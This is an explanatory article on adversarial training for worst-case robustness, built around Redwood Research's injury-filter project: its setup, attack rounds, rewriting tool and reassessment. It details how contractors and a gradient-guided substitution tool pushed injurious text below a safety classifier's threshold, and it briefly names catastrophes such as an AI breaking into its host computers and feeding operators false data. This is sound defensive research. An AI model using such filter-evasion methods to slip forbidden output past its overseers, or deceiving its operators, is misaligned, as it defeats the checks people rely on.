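# Adversarial training for worst-case robustness: filtering a generator and training on the failures an adversary finds

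## Rare failures and the generator-plus-filter setup

Adversarial training is a machine learning method for making a model fail less often in the worst case. An adversary (a person, a program or another model) searches for inputs on which the model errs, and developers train the model on those inputs. Early work on the method focused on image classifiers, which an attacker can fool with changes too small for a person to see. Developers now also use it on language models and on the filters that check a language model's output before anyone reads it. In a common setup for text, a model called the generator proposes outputs, and a classifier (or filter) scores each one for some forbidden property and blocks those that score too high.

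Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a small system of this kind in 2021 and 2022. Its language model receives three sentences of a story and writes the next one, in which no character may be injured. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) uses injury as a stand-in for whatever a much more powerful system must never do. The researchers chose this task because people without special training can recognise a failure and fairly small models can do acceptably well.

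### Average-case and worst-case performance

Most measures of a language model are averages, such as readers' average rating of how well a few thousand completions continue their stories. Completions that describe injuries barely affect such an average, because they are rare and can still be well written. When labellers reviewed about 100,000 randomly drawn completions for Redwood, they marked 2.4% as injurious. Worst-case performance is how well the system does on the input it handles worst.

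Even a direct count of injuries misses failures that are rare enough. Suppose one in a million of a system's outputs contains an injury to a character. A team that reads 50,000 outputs will find no injuries about 95% of the time. If a service then publishes 300 million outputs from the same system, around 300 will contain an injury.

Ziegler and colleagues call a setting high-stakes when it has both a measure of ordinary performance and a notion of catastrophic failure. The goal is a model that avoids every catastrophe in deployment and still does well on the ordinary measure. In a low-stakes setting, no single action is catastrophic, so good average performance is enough. They also assume an overseer who can reliably recognise catastrophes in new examples during training but is too expensive to consult on every output afterwards. For instance, people might closely examine a few tens of thousands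 of outputs, but not hundreds of millions. Some failures will therefore stay uncorrected by default, either because inputs in deployment differ from the training data or because the failure is so improbable that it never occurred in training.

The assumption about the overseer removes a large difficulty, as Ziegler explained to Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, an interview of August 2022. He divided the problem of keeping powerful AI systems to their intended purpose into two parts, crediting the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. First, people may be unable to tell a good action from a bad one. Second, even if they judge perfectly during training, the system has to get things right when nobody is checking. The high-stakes setting isolates the second part. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger takes a matching standard from Christiano,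 under which a model succeeds if it always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average. This is weaker than requiring the best possible behaviour on every input, which is part of why anyone hopes to meet it.

### The system in symbols

Let $x$ be the prompt and $y$ a completion. The generator is a probability distribution $g(y\mid x)$ over completions. The classifier gives each pair a score $c(x,y)$ between 0 and 1, and a higher score means that an injury is more likely by the classifier's estimate. The developers choose a threshold $t$. When $c(x,y)\le t$ the system releases the completion. When $c(x,y)>t$ it blocks the completion and either refuses to answer or draws again from the generator, until the filter accepts something. The redrawing is called rejection sampling, and the generator and filter together make up the filtered generator. Its outputs follow the distribution

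$$g_t(y\mid x)=\frac{g(y\mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[c(x,y)\le t]}{\sum_{y'}g(y'\mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[c(x,y')\le t]},$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. In words, the filter deletes the completions that score above $t$, and the relative odds of the rest stay as they were. A filter can only remove. It never supplies a better sentence than the generator had to offer.

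Four things can happen to a completion:

| | Score at or below $t$: released | Score above $t$: blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **Adds an injury** | False negative: the injury reaches the reader. This is the catastrophe. | True positive: nobody sees the injury, and the system redraws or refuses. |
| **Adds no injury** | True negative: ordinary, useful output. | False positive: an acceptable sentence is lost, and the system redraws or refuses. |

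Passing a harmful output is much worse than blocking a harmless one. In one prompt on which an early Redwood classifier failed, the narrator aims a gun at a man and pulls the trigger. The classifier scored the completion, "It had the effect that you'd expect," as safe. In a high-stakes setting, releasing one such output is a failure, whereas blocking a harmless sentence only means sampling again or, at worst, refusing. Developers can therefore accept many false positives to avoid one false negative, but not an unlimited number, since a filter that blocks everything is useless. Shlegeris (2021), in *Redwood Research's current project*, wanted a "conservative" filter, meaning one that never passes a dangerous output but may reject safe ones as long as the quality of the remaining outputs does not drop much.

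The false negative rate is the share of forbidden outputs that the filter lets through, and the false positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it blocks. Neither is quite the number that matters to the reader, which is the share of *released* outputs that contain an injury. Suppose that on some prompt a fraction $p$ of the generator's raw completions are injurious, and that the filter has false negative rate $\beta$ and false positive rate $\alpha$ there. Then

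$$\Pr(\text{released completion is injurious})=\frac{p\beta}{p\beta+(1-p)(1-\alpha)}.$$

If, for example, $\beta=0.1\%$, $\alpha=25\%$ and 2.4% of the raw completions are injurious, about one released completion in 30,000 will be injurious. If a prompt breaks off in the middle of a sword fight and 95% of its raw completions are injurious, the same error rates make about one released completion in 40 injurious. The system needs about 26 draws on average to release anything on that prompt, and nearly every draw is another chance for the filter to let an injury through. Ziegler gave Filan this as the reason for estimating the failure rate of the whole system, because a classifier's error rate on random completions understates the danger of the bad prompts. Shlegeris points out that making the filter stricter as it rejects more completions of a prompt would partly remedy this.

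### Not a generative adversarial network

The generator-plus-filter setup is different from a generative adversarial network (GAN), though both use a generator and a classifier and are described as adversarial. In a GAN, a generator learns to imitate real data while a discriminator learns to tell real samples from generated ones (*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2017) describes the simplest version as a zero-sum game in which the discriminator maximises its payoff and the generator minimises it. In the ideal case, the game ends when the generated data match the real data and the discriminator, unable to tell them apart, outputs one half for everything.

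With a filtered generator, the developers train only the classifier, and they want it to keep distinguishing sentences that add an injury from those that don't. A person labels each sentence on that basis, regardless of whether a human or a machine wrote it. Attacks come from outside the system, from whoever is searching for failures. Shlegeris's 2021 plan included a later step of training a single generator with the classifier as its reward, but the system Redwood reported in 2022 used a fixed generator with a trained filter.

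### The objective

Ordinary training picks the model parameters that give the smallest average loss, where the loss is a number that grows with the model's error. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an adversary inside the average. With $u$ for an input and $z$ for its correct label (their own letters would clash with the prompt and completion above), the objective is

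$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(u,z)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,\,u+\delta,\,z)\Big].$$

For each example $u$ from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, the adversary picks the alteration $\delta$ from an allowed set $\mathcal{S}$ that makes the loss $L$ largest. Training then chooses the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average of these worst-case losses. The inner maximisation is therefore the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. For images, $\mathcal{S}$ is often the set of alterations that change no pixel by more than some small amount $\varepsilon$. If the worst-case loss is small across the data, no alteration in $\mathcal{S}$ does much damage on those examples, but this guarantee does not cover alterations outside $\mathcal{S}$.

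The maximum matters because random alterations are a poor substitute for searching for harmful ones. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attacked a classifier of handwritten digits by shifting every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raised the loss. The classifier got 89.4% of the attacked images wrong. Training on such images cut the error to 17.9%, while training on images with random noise of the same size left it at 86.2% for one type of noise and 90.4% for another.

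For the injury filter, the input is a whole prompt and completion, and the allowed set is any realistic text. No original example remains for the alteration to stay close to, so the average over the data drops out:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{T}}L\big(\theta,(x,y),h(x,y)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of all realistic prompt-and-completion pairs and $h(x,y)$ is the label that a careful human would give. (If $L$ counted only false negatives, blocking everything would be optimal, which is why the measure of ordinary quality has to stay in the problem.)

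Most of the practical difficulty comes from replacing $z$ with $h(x,y)$. A picture of a seven is still a seven after every pixel has changed slightly, so the attacked image can keep its old label. Goodfellow and colleagues describe this as a heuristic labeller that copies labels from nearby points. In a sentence, changing one word from "hit" to "missed" can remove the injury, so somebody has to read every candidate. A second model could label the candidates automatically, but Ziegler told Filan that a model that could reliably detect whether the injury was still there ought to have been the filter in the first place. Labels therefore cost money, and a team gets thousands of adversarial examples, whereas an image researcher can compute as many as the training run needs.

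The search is also harder to trust when the input can be any realistic text. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points in the small box of allowed changes around each of several images, and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They acknowledge that an isolated, much worse change could still exist, but the result is decent evidence that their search gets near the maximum inside the box. Realistic text has no such box to draw starting points from. A failure found by an adversary still shows that the worst case is at least that bad, but a search that finds none shows much less.

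The text problem is narrower in one respect, because the filter has to catch only one kind of behaviour, wherever it occurs, while the image classifier must get every class right under attack.

### The loop

In practice developers approximate the objective by going round a loop:

1. **Attack.** The adversary looks for completions that add an injury and still score below the threshold.
2. **Label.** The overseer reads each candidate and decides whether the injury is really there. Without this step the classifier would learn the adversary's mistakes.
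3. **Retrain.** The developers add the labelled examples to the training data and train the classifier on the enlarged set.
4. **Attack again.** The adversary turns to the new classifier, since the examples from step 1 were failures of the old one.

The loop's speed depends mostly on who does steps 1 and 2. Goodfellow and colleagues computed new adversarial images against the current model throughout training, with no human involved. Redwood needed contractors to write the attacks and other people to check them, and ran the loop three times, with a different type of attack each time.

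Adversarial training took about eight years to get from classifying digits to filtering stories. Christian Szegedy and co-workers had already found that barely visible changes could fool image classifiers, but their search was too slow to train on extensively. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues introduced an attack that was fast enough. Mądry and colleagues supplied the min-max objective in 2017 and traced its form back to the statistician Abraham Wald. In 2018 Christiano proposed using the method against catastrophic failures by training an adversary to search for inputs that cause a catastrophe and feeding whatever it finds back into training. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, had people attack a classifier of offensive language, retrained it on the sentences that got through, and repeated the process. Their attackers used less profanity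 and more figurative language and negation than existing datasets contain, and the retrained classifiers were harder to fool. Redwood Research then took up a project that Christiano had suggested and combined human attackers with his aim of eliminating catastrophic failures. Its 2022 filter took contractors about twice as long to defeat and did no worse on ordinary prompts.

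## A complete run: Redwood Research's injury filter

### The models and the ordinary data

Ziegler and colleagues built the generator and the filter from publicly available language models. For the generator, they trained GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters) on stories from a fan fiction archive of about 300 GB, so that it would continue a prompt in their style. For the filter, they used DeBERTa-v3-large (304 million parameters), which analyses text rather than writing it.

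To make an ordinary example, the researchers took four consecutive sentences from a story, kept the first three as the prompt and replaced the fourth with the generator's one-sentence completion. They call the prompt and completion together a snippet.

The researchers had trained the generator on only a small part of the archive, in alphabetical order of filename, and that part contained a lot of fiction about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. Ziegler told Filan that this was an early mistake, and that it was awkward to correct because all their labelled data so far used the generator's completions. He said it could matter because the random test snippets might cover only the kinds of injury that occur in spy stories, and because a weaker generator would set a lower standard of quality for the filter to preserve. Judging by the sample outputs, neither he nor Filan thought the quality had suffered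 much.

A random sample would have contained few injuries, so the researchers selected snippets likely to contain one using rules of thumb, such as looking for the word "sliced" in a passage that mentioned a weapon and no food. This raised the share of injuries to 10% in an initial training set of 166,210 snippets. Over 100 people labeled snippets during the project, though 25 of them supplied more than 95% of the labels. Labelers could answer "Yes", "No" or "Unsure", and the researchers treated "Unsure" as an injury in training to make the classifier cautious. The researchers also repeated each injurious snippet up to five times, since harmless ones still outnumbered them. The classifier trained only on this set is the baseline.

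### Three rounds of attack

In the first round, contractors typed any prompt and completion into a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if it scored below 5% and they believed the completion added an injury. Partway through, the researchers swapped in a classifier trained on some of the submissions, to push the contractors towards new ideas. The round produced 1,492 training examples. Labellers found an injury in only 46% of them, so most of the examples were not real failures of the filter.

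Writing an attack by hand takes much longer than checking one. For the second round, the researchers therefore gave GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, a few examples of paraphrasing and had it rewrite the contractors' snippets with new names and details. They discarded every paraphrase that the classifier blocked and kept sampling until they had five to ten that it let through for each original. People then labelled the 12,514 paraphrases that went into training and found an injury in 21%. This low share is roughly what one would expect from the selection, because paraphrases that accidentally drop the injury get low scores and most of them are therefore kept.

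The third round used contractors again, now with software that helped them rewrite existing snippets. It gave 4,904 training examples, 62% of them injurious.

| Round | Attack | Training examples | Share with an injury | Injurious examples (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contractors writing freely | 1,492 | 46% | 690 |
| 2 | GPT-3 paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% | 2,600 |
| 3 | Contractors with the rewriting tool | 4,904 | 62% | 3,000 |

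After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. This gave them four classifiers to compare: the baseline, "+manual", "+paraphrases" and "+tool-assisted", which was trained on all three kinds of attack. For each, they trained 25 versions with different settings and random seeds, and kept the one that missed the fewest injuries at a fixed level of strictness.

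All four classifiers trained on 166,210 snippets. Adversarial snippets replaced an equal number of randomly chosen ordinary ones, so the final classifier trained on 147,300 ordinary snippets and 18,910 adversarial ones. Without this control, a later classifier might have done better simply because it had more data. But about a third of the adversarial snippets contained an injury, compared with a tenth of the ordinary ones, so the later classifiers also saw more distinct injuries, which could explain some of their gain.

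### The rewriting tool

In the third round, the software gave the contractor a snippet that already contained an injury, so the contractor didn't have to invent a scene. The contractor had to alter the snippet until its score fell below 5% while keeping the injury. Two features helped with the rewriting.

The first was a menu of substitutions. When the contractor clicked on a token (a word or part of a word), the tool used a second language model to find plausible replacements and sorted them by how much each would lower the classifier's score. The contractor could also click between two words for suggested insertions.

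The second feature highlighted in yellow the words with the most influence on the score. A language model represents the $i$-th token internally as a list of numbers $e_i$, called its embedding. With $c$ for the classifier's output, the tool calculated

$$s_i=\left\lVert\frac{\partial c}{\partial e_i}\right\rVert,$$

which measures how quickly the output would change if the embedding of token $i$ shifted slightly. A high value suggests that replacing this word will move the score a lot, though it doesn't tell the contractor which replacement to choose.

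One session that Ziegler and colleagues recorded, against the +manual classifier, took 23 minutes. In the original snippet, a character spots a possible survivor among rubble, and the narrator had expected to search through more than a hundred bodies. The classifier scored it 0.67. Substitutions from the menu, mostly in the prompt, lowered the score to 0.27 and then 0.066. The attacker then typed in a clause about hoping to find one survivor, which raised the score to 0.11. More substitutions lowered it to 0.0059, another handwritten change raised it to 0.072, and the session ended at 0.002, just under the 0.0021 threshold below which the +manual filter would release a completion. By the last few steps, the injury had become much harder to see, because the narrator was "tearing around like a hundred mummified rotting bodies", which a reader could take for a figure of speech.

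The contractors could edit the completion as well as the prompt, so they often produced sentences that the generator would hardly ever write. Ziegler told Filan that a rule against such sentences would have confused the contractors and yielded less data. He also wanted to know how hard it would be for a generator to get an injury past the filter if it were trying to, and such a generator would not restrict itself to its usual sentences.

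### The attempt at an automatic adversary

The researchers also tried to train a language model to write the attacks. They had no automatic check for injuries, so they couldn't reward the model directly for success. Instead, they trained two classifiers on somewhat different data and rewarded the model for writing snippets on which the two strongly disagreed, since one of them must be wrong about any such snippet.

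Many of the snippets the model generated were harmless sentences that one classifier had flagged by mistake, whereas the researchers wanted injuries that a classifier had missed. The model also kept producing similar snippets, a common problem when a generator learns from a reward. The researchers tried PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) and FUDGE (which steers a model's output as it writes), but neither showed enough promise for them to collect careful data on it.

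A related idea worked better. Ziegler told Filan that the team had asked people to label snippets on which a group of classifiers disagreed, and that this made each label more useful than random sampling did. The improvement was too small to include in the paper. The team used disagreement only to choose which existing snippets people would read, so a harmless snippet used up one label but didn't train an adversary to write more like it.

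### How much harder the filter became to beat

To measure the gain, the researchers had contractors attack all four classifiers with the tool and collected 14 days of data. Each contractor worked on one classifier a day, in random order and without knowing which it was. Contractors clocked in and out, and the researchers divided the total time spent on each classifier by the number of successful attacks on it. An attack counted only if other contractors confirmed the injury and the classifier's score fell below the filter's real threshold of around 0.2%, a stricter standard than in training.

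Against each successive classifier, a successful attack took longer. A smaller experiment compared the baseline and the final classifier with and without the tool, and gave these average times, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Minutes per successful attack | Baseline | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 (12 to 14) | 26 (24 to 29) |
| Without the tool | 20 (16 to 24) | 44 (31 to 67) |

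Adversarial training therefore doubled the time that contractors with the tool needed to beat the classifier. It multiplied the time for contractors without the tool by 2.2, although the interval for that figure runs from 1.5 to 3.5. But a contractor with the tool needed 26 minutes to beat the final classifier, not much more than the 20 minutes that a contractor without it needed to beat the baseline. An attacker who acquired the tool would therefore undo most of the defenders' gain from three rounds of training.

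The increase at the intermediate stages is better evidence of real robustness than the final doubling. The +manual and +paraphrases classifiers had never trained on tool-assisted rewrites, but contractors with the tool still took longer to beat them than to beat the baseline, so some of what those classifiers learned must have carried over from one style of attack to another. The attacks were still similar, since contractors wrote both the manual examples and the tool-assisted rewrites, and GPT-3 paraphrased the manual examples.

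Ziegler and colleagues then tested every classifier on the attacks that had fooled each of the others. A classifier misses every attack in its own set, because the tool only accepted snippets that had fooled it. On the other sets, later classifiers had lower false negative rates than earlier ones. The final classifier caught most attacks that had fooled its predecessors, but attacks that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones.

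This asymmetry matters because any two classifiers with different training will disagree about some snippets. If training had only replaced old weaknesses with new ones, the earlier classifiers would have caught many of the attacks that fooled the final one. They didn't, which suggests that the remaining weaknesses were there from the start and that training removed others without adding many.

The remaining failures also looked milder. One researcher rated ten snippets per classifier from 1 (no injury) to 10 (a specific injury of the most severe kind), without knowing which classifier each had fooled. The average rating was somewhat lower for the classifiers with more adversarial training. The worst of the ten snippets that fooled the baseline revealed that a character had only one hand left. The worst of the ten that fooled the final classifier described a woman in the afterlife whose father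 was there smiling at her, which implies that he had died.

This evidence is weak because it comes from forty snippets and one rater, who was from the team that built the filter. The labels on the attacks were also less certain than those on ordinary text, as labellers disagreed about 10.2% of the adversarial test snippets and about 0.39% of the ordinary ones. Because of a misunderstanding with the labelling company, labellers had no "Unsure" option in the final tests, and Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that many borderline snippets were therefore labelled as injuries. The times in the table therefore mostly measure how long it took to find a doubtful failure rather than a blatant one.

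### Performance on ordinary text

A filter that had become harder to attack might have become worse on ordinary text, so the researchers ran all four classifiers on 100,033 new snippets, the same random sample that gave the 2.4% injury rate. Two people had labelled each snippet and a third had settled disagreements; 2,447 snippets contained an injury. To test quality separately, raters compared a filtered and an unfiltered completion for each of 5,000 prompts. A score of 50% means that they liked both equally.

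| Classifier | Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | False positive rate | Preference for filtered output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 25.5% | 49.3% ± 0.71 |
| +manual | 3 | 27.0% | 49.6% ± 0.72 |
| +paraphrases | 2 | 27.8% | 49.2% ± 0.73 |
| +tool-assisted | 2 | 24.5% | 49.4% ± 0.67 |

All four filters blocked about a quarter of the harmless completions, but output quality barely changed. The thresholds could be this strict because a story can continue acceptably in many ways, so the generator could try another sentence when one was blocked.

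Adversarial training had no visible effect on the failure rate on random text. The baseline missed 2 injuries out of 2,447. After three rounds of attacks, labelling and retraining, the final classifier also missed 2, even though adversarial training had displaced 11% of the ordinary training data. The low failure rate came from ordinary training and a strict threshold.

The test was too small to reliably detect even a large improvement. A classifier that misses two injuries on average in a test of this size will miss none about 14% of the time by chance, so even a perfect result from the final classifier would have proved little. The weighted estimate for the filtered generator as a whole fell from 3.0 to 2.2 injuries per 100,000 released completions, but the confidence intervals overlap almost entirely. The researchers also compared the classifiers at looser thresholds, where all of them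 miss more injuries and a difference would be easier to see, but found no meaningful difference. This makes it more likely that adversarial training left the random failure rate about the same. Ziegler told Filan that the team had hoped for more, but that the result was not very surprising in hindsight.

The four classifiers missed only four distinct snippets between them. The researchers judged just one clearly injurious, a completion that mentions a character who has died. The first three classifiers missed it and the final one caught it. The final classifier instead missed a remark that a character "didn't look so good" the last time the speaker saw him, which might mean that he was injured, ill or perhaps drunk. Its other miss, which all four classifiers shared, only hints that someone has died. Judged by severity, the final classifier did slightly better than the count of misses suggests,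 but a difference of one snippet could easily be chance.

Adversarial training may have made the filter too strict on a few prompts. Ziegler and colleagues list the prompts on which the filter rejected all 100 of the generator's attempts: 4 for the baseline, 3 for +manual, 9 for +paraphrases and 13 for the final classifier. Many of them leave little room for a harmless sentence, such as one that breaks off as the narrator feels for blood on a man lying motionless after a gunshot. Others look innocent, including two on which the +paraphrases filter rejected every attempt, one about a fishing trip and one about why some people have eyes of two colours. Thirteen prompts out of 5,000 hardly affect an average, so the increase would be consistent with a classifier that had become more likely to reject particular subjects while blocking no more text overall. The numbers are also small enough that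 the increase may mean nothing.

### The reassessment of September 2022

Ziegler and colleagues published the paper in the main track of NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference. By then they thought less of it themselves. Ziegler had called the results "a little bit disappointing" in his August interview with Filan, and in September he posted a fuller reassessment under his username (dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*). He wrote that the team had tried to build a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury, and had fallen well short. He also regretted that Redwood's original announcement had given too favourable an impression.

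The most striking new evidence was a blatant failure. Nate Thomas, one of the paper's authors, used the rewriting tool to build a snippet in which a couple talk quietly among flowers and the completion begins "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly". The sentence then trails off into a list of patrol vehicles and night-time spying. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough for the filter to release it. The search took around 40 minutes. (In the paper's appendix, where a heart explodes instead of the eyes, Ziegler and colleagues put it at about an hour.)

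Thomas could edit the completion as well as the prompt, and he replaced many of its words with the tool's suggestions, so the generator would almost certainly never have produced it. The snippet is therefore weak evidence of how often the filtered generator fails on ordinary prompts, but it does much more to undermine the claim that the failures had become milder. The contractors took an average of 26 minutes to find a borderline case, and Thomas, a member of the research team, produced an unmistakable death in not much more time. This was one search by someone who knew the system well, but it shows that the contractors' examples were mild at least as much because of how they searched as because of what the filter could withstand.

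In the comments on the post, the researcher Quintin Pope reported that GPT-3 also failed to spot the injury when he asked directly, but found it when he had it go through the text step by step. Thomas replied that he had built the example to fool this classifier, so one should expect a different model to do better on it. The fair test would measure how easily someone could find a failure of GPT-3 by attacking it with the same tools.

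### Why the filter stayed fragile

The classifier had hardly learned from its adversarial data. When dmz checked the final training results with an ordinary cut-off of 50% instead of the strict threshold, the classifier labelled as harmless more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites in the validation set (data kept out of training to check progress). Most of those rewrites contained an injury.

The post and the paper differ on how many of the tool-assisted rewrites described injuries. The share in the training set is 79% in the post but 62% in the paper, which also reports 67% for the validation set. Perhaps one source counts the "Unsure" labels and the other leaves them out, but the researchers don't explain the difference in either place. The conclusion holds with any of these figures, because a classifier that calls nearly everything harmless is wrong about most of the set.

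This result can be reconciled with the paper, in which each classifier missed very few validation examples of the kinds it had trained on. Training may have raised the rewrites' scores from below the 0.2% threshold to above it, but left them far below 50%. The filter would then block the rewrites while still rating each one as probably harmless. The safety margin would be thin, so a few more substitutions could bring such a snippet back under the threshold.

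dmz's explanation was that the models were too small to learn much from roughly 6,000 adversarial examples. Two earlier failures in the paper are consistent with this. The researchers had worried that the large ordinary dataset would drown out the adversarial one, so they tried showing the classifier each adversarial example three to five times as often, and the effect was close to zero. They also tried loss functions that concentrated on scores near the threshold, and got classifiers that behaved much like the originals. Neither experiment is conclusive, since the team collected no rigorous data on them, but they suggest that giving the same examples more weight would not have been enough.

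The contractors' instructions made matters worse. Redwood had asked them to minimize the score while keeping the completion injurious, and the easiest way to do that was to make the injury barely noticeable. In a typical example, a woman who has just slit someone's throat tells her companion that he "made it look so damned easy yesterday". The reader has to infer that he slit a throat the day before. dmz was not surprised that blatant failures survived, since the training data contained so few of them. He would have rewarded contractors for the severity of the injury instead.

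The contractors also had little reason to vary their methods. The researchers updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted rewrites, so many contractors kept using tricks that had already worked. Frequent retraining on small batches would have made each trick stop working soon after it appeared, and the contractors would have had to find new ones. A large part of the 4,904 examples may therefore have taught the classifier the same few lessons.

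dmz's most serious doubt concerned the doubling of attack times. He suspected that much of the gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the attack's style. Text that someone has altered word by word to satisfy a classifier tends to read strangely, with odd synonyms and unlikely turns of phrase. A classifier can score well on such text by becoming wary of the strangeness without understanding injuries any better. It would then block later attacks of the same sort and remain just as easy to fool with natural prose.

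The experiment doesn't show how far this is true. The contractors who were timed attacking the final classifier used the same tool as those who had supplied its training data, so a classifier that recognised the tool's style would have looked robust. The +manual and +paraphrases classifiers also resisted the tool better than the baseline, which is some evidence against this suspicion because they weren't trained on its output. But Thomas's snippet is very strange, and the final classifier let it through. More rounds of training might have helped. Once the classifier blocked everything that looked like an attack, contractors would have had to write snippets that looked like ordinary fiction, and training on those should improve performance on ordinary fiction as well.

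dmz also came to think that Redwood had chosen an unsuitable task. A small model can let an injury through simply because it doesn't understand the scene, and a larger model would make fewer such mistakes whether or not anyone had trained it adversarially. Redwood was more concerned about catastrophes that a system can only bring about because it is capable, such as breaking into the computers on which it runs and feeding its operators false data. A system should find it easy to avoid those, since it only has to refrain. To get closer to that case, he would have counted only vividly described injuries and trained the generator itself to avoid writing them. A very weak model would then almost never fail, because a vivid description of an injury takes some skill to write.

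He was more positive about the rewriting tool. He said it made contractors twice as fast, though the measured times imply about 1.5 times as fast against the baseline and 1.7 times against the final classifier. But he guessed that the advantage would be much greater for severe failures like Thomas's, which had needed several passes of substitution and would have been painstaking to write unaided. If so, Redwood had made more progress on attack than on defence. That is still useful to a defender, who needs strong attacks for both training and testing.

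As dmz said, the project did not show that adversarial training can't work on such a task, because mistakes in the training process could explain the outcome. He took the outcome as evidence that a team that makes many mistakes won't easily achieve robustness in a difficult setting. Thomas, replying later to a critique of Redwood, also conceded that the project had involved important mistakes. But he denied that the team had misunderstood the state of the field, saying they had reviewed the literature and consulted experts before they started.

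### The follow-up

Redwood did not repeat the experiment with these corrections. When a reader asked why, dmz answered that the team expected to learn faster from simpler problems, and that changing the task and training the generator would have meant starting almost from scratch anyway.

In the simpler problems, a short program would recognise failures, so the team could attack and retrain as often as it liked without a human labeller. dmz hoped to learn, among other things, how often one has to update the model and whether training on weak attacks protects against stronger ones. Ziegler had told Filan in August that the work was under way, and that Redwood's interpretability team (which studies the internal workings of models) had some very preliminary attacks on the resulting models.

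Redwood does not appear to have published results from these tasks. In his later reply, Thomas said Redwood's most significant output was causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of what happens inside a neural network.

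## Defining the failure and setting the filter's threshold

Before developers can train or attack a filter, they must decide what counts as a failure and write the rule down so that dozens of people will apply it the same way. Then they have to choose how suspicious an output must look before the filter blocks it.

### A definition that labellers can apply

Ziegler and colleagues classed a completion as injurious if, on the most natural reading, a living person or animal suffered a new injury in it, or an injury in the prompt turned out to be worse than the prompt had suggested. The injury had to begin by the end of the completion and be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death counted. The labellers also had a separate document with further examples and rulings on edge cases.

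Most of these clauses resolve questions that labellers would otherwise answer differently. Surge AI, a company that supplied many of the labellers, mentions having to decide whether a hard shove or a slap on the arm was violent, which the minimum severity settles. The word "living" excludes damage to skeletons and robots. But in *Redwood Research's current project*, Shlegeris describes labellers asking about vampires, who are undead but quite human, and the Terminator, who is a cyborg. He also mentions fan fiction in which characters who seem non-sentient later turn out to be sentient. A labeller who sees four sentences of such a story can't know which rule applies.

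The phrase "most natural reading" matters most when the completion contains no violent words. In one snippet, a man promises to send a text message about the weather if he wounds his target, and the completion is a message predicting snow. Someone who reads it with the prompt will understand that he has wounded the target, but a definition based on vocabulary would miss the injury. The clause about worsening injuries is harder to apply. In another snippet, a character says that a cut on someone's arm will need sewing up, and the completion adds that somebody will have to stay for a couple of nights. That may mean the wound is worse than it looked, but the researchers thought other readings were plausible.

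Labellers also need a list of what is allowed, especially content that resembles the forbidden kind. For an injury filter, the list might include weapons that nobody uses, recovery from an old wound and damage to machines. Without it, cautious labellers may mark anything that mentions blood, and a classifier trained on their labels will learn to block the whole subject. All four of Redwood's classifiers blocked a completion in which a boy who has already cut himself says that it doesn't hurt and carries on practising. A strict threshold will cause some such errors however good the labels are, but examples of permitted sentences can help the classifier learn the difference. Developers of later filters write out these rules in a long document, which Anthropic calls a constitution.

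### "Unsure" labels and disagreement

Redwood's policy of counting "Unsure" as an injury in training has little effect on ordinary text, where doubtful cases are rare, but a large effect on adversarial text. When contractors began using the rewriting tool, labellers answered "Yes" to 40% of their snippets, "Unsure" to 30% and "No" to 30%. By the end, the split was 70%, 20% and 10%. The policy therefore raised the share of positive examples from 40% to 70% at the start, and from 70% to 90% at the end.

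Counting doubtful sentences as failures adds at most some false positives in training, but in a test it makes the filter look worse than it is, because every doubtful sentence that the filter releases raises the measured failure rate. Removing the "Unsure" option, as happened by mistake in Redwood's final tests, doesn't solve this, since labellers must then guess and their doubts aren't recorded. Keeping the option and reporting the failure rate both with and without the doubtful cases would be more informative.

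Disagreement between labellers also limits how low an error rate a test can measure. Suppose a fraction $q$ of labellers would call some snippet injurious. Whatever the classifier decides, it will contradict a randomly chosen labeller at least $\min(q,1-q)$ of the time. Two random labellers contradict each other with probability $2q(1-q)$, and for every $q$

$$q(1-q)\;\le\;\min(q,1-q)\;\le\;2q(1-q).$$

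If two labellers disagree on a share $d$ of the snippets, even the best possible classifier will disagree with a single labeller's labels on between $d/2$ and $d$ of them. Redwood's labellers disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary test snippets and 10.2% of adversarial ones. An ideal classifier would therefore appear wrong on 0.2% to 0.39% of ordinary snippets and 5.1% to 10.2% of adversarial ones.

Redwood reduced labeling errors by asking a third person to settle each disagreement. If all the disagreements were independent slips of attention, majority voting would leave only about one wrong label among the 100,033 ordinary test snippets. But many disagreements come from ambiguous sentences, where a third vote determines the label without showing that it is right. A third vote decided about 390 of the ordinary labels. Each of the four classifiers missed two or three injuries, so a few debatable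 votes could have changed their ranking.

### Failures of understanding and failures of competence

A filter can miss an injury because it misinterprets the scene. In Shlegeris's example, priests aim deadly spells at a character called Fil, and the completion is "A few did. And they were successful." Some of Redwood's early classifiers passed it. Shlegeris then had generative models continue the whole passage. The smaller ones, including Redwood's own generator, continued as if nothing had happened to Fil, and only the largest GPT-3 model continued it correctly. He concluded that the classifier had probably failed to identify what "successful" referred to.

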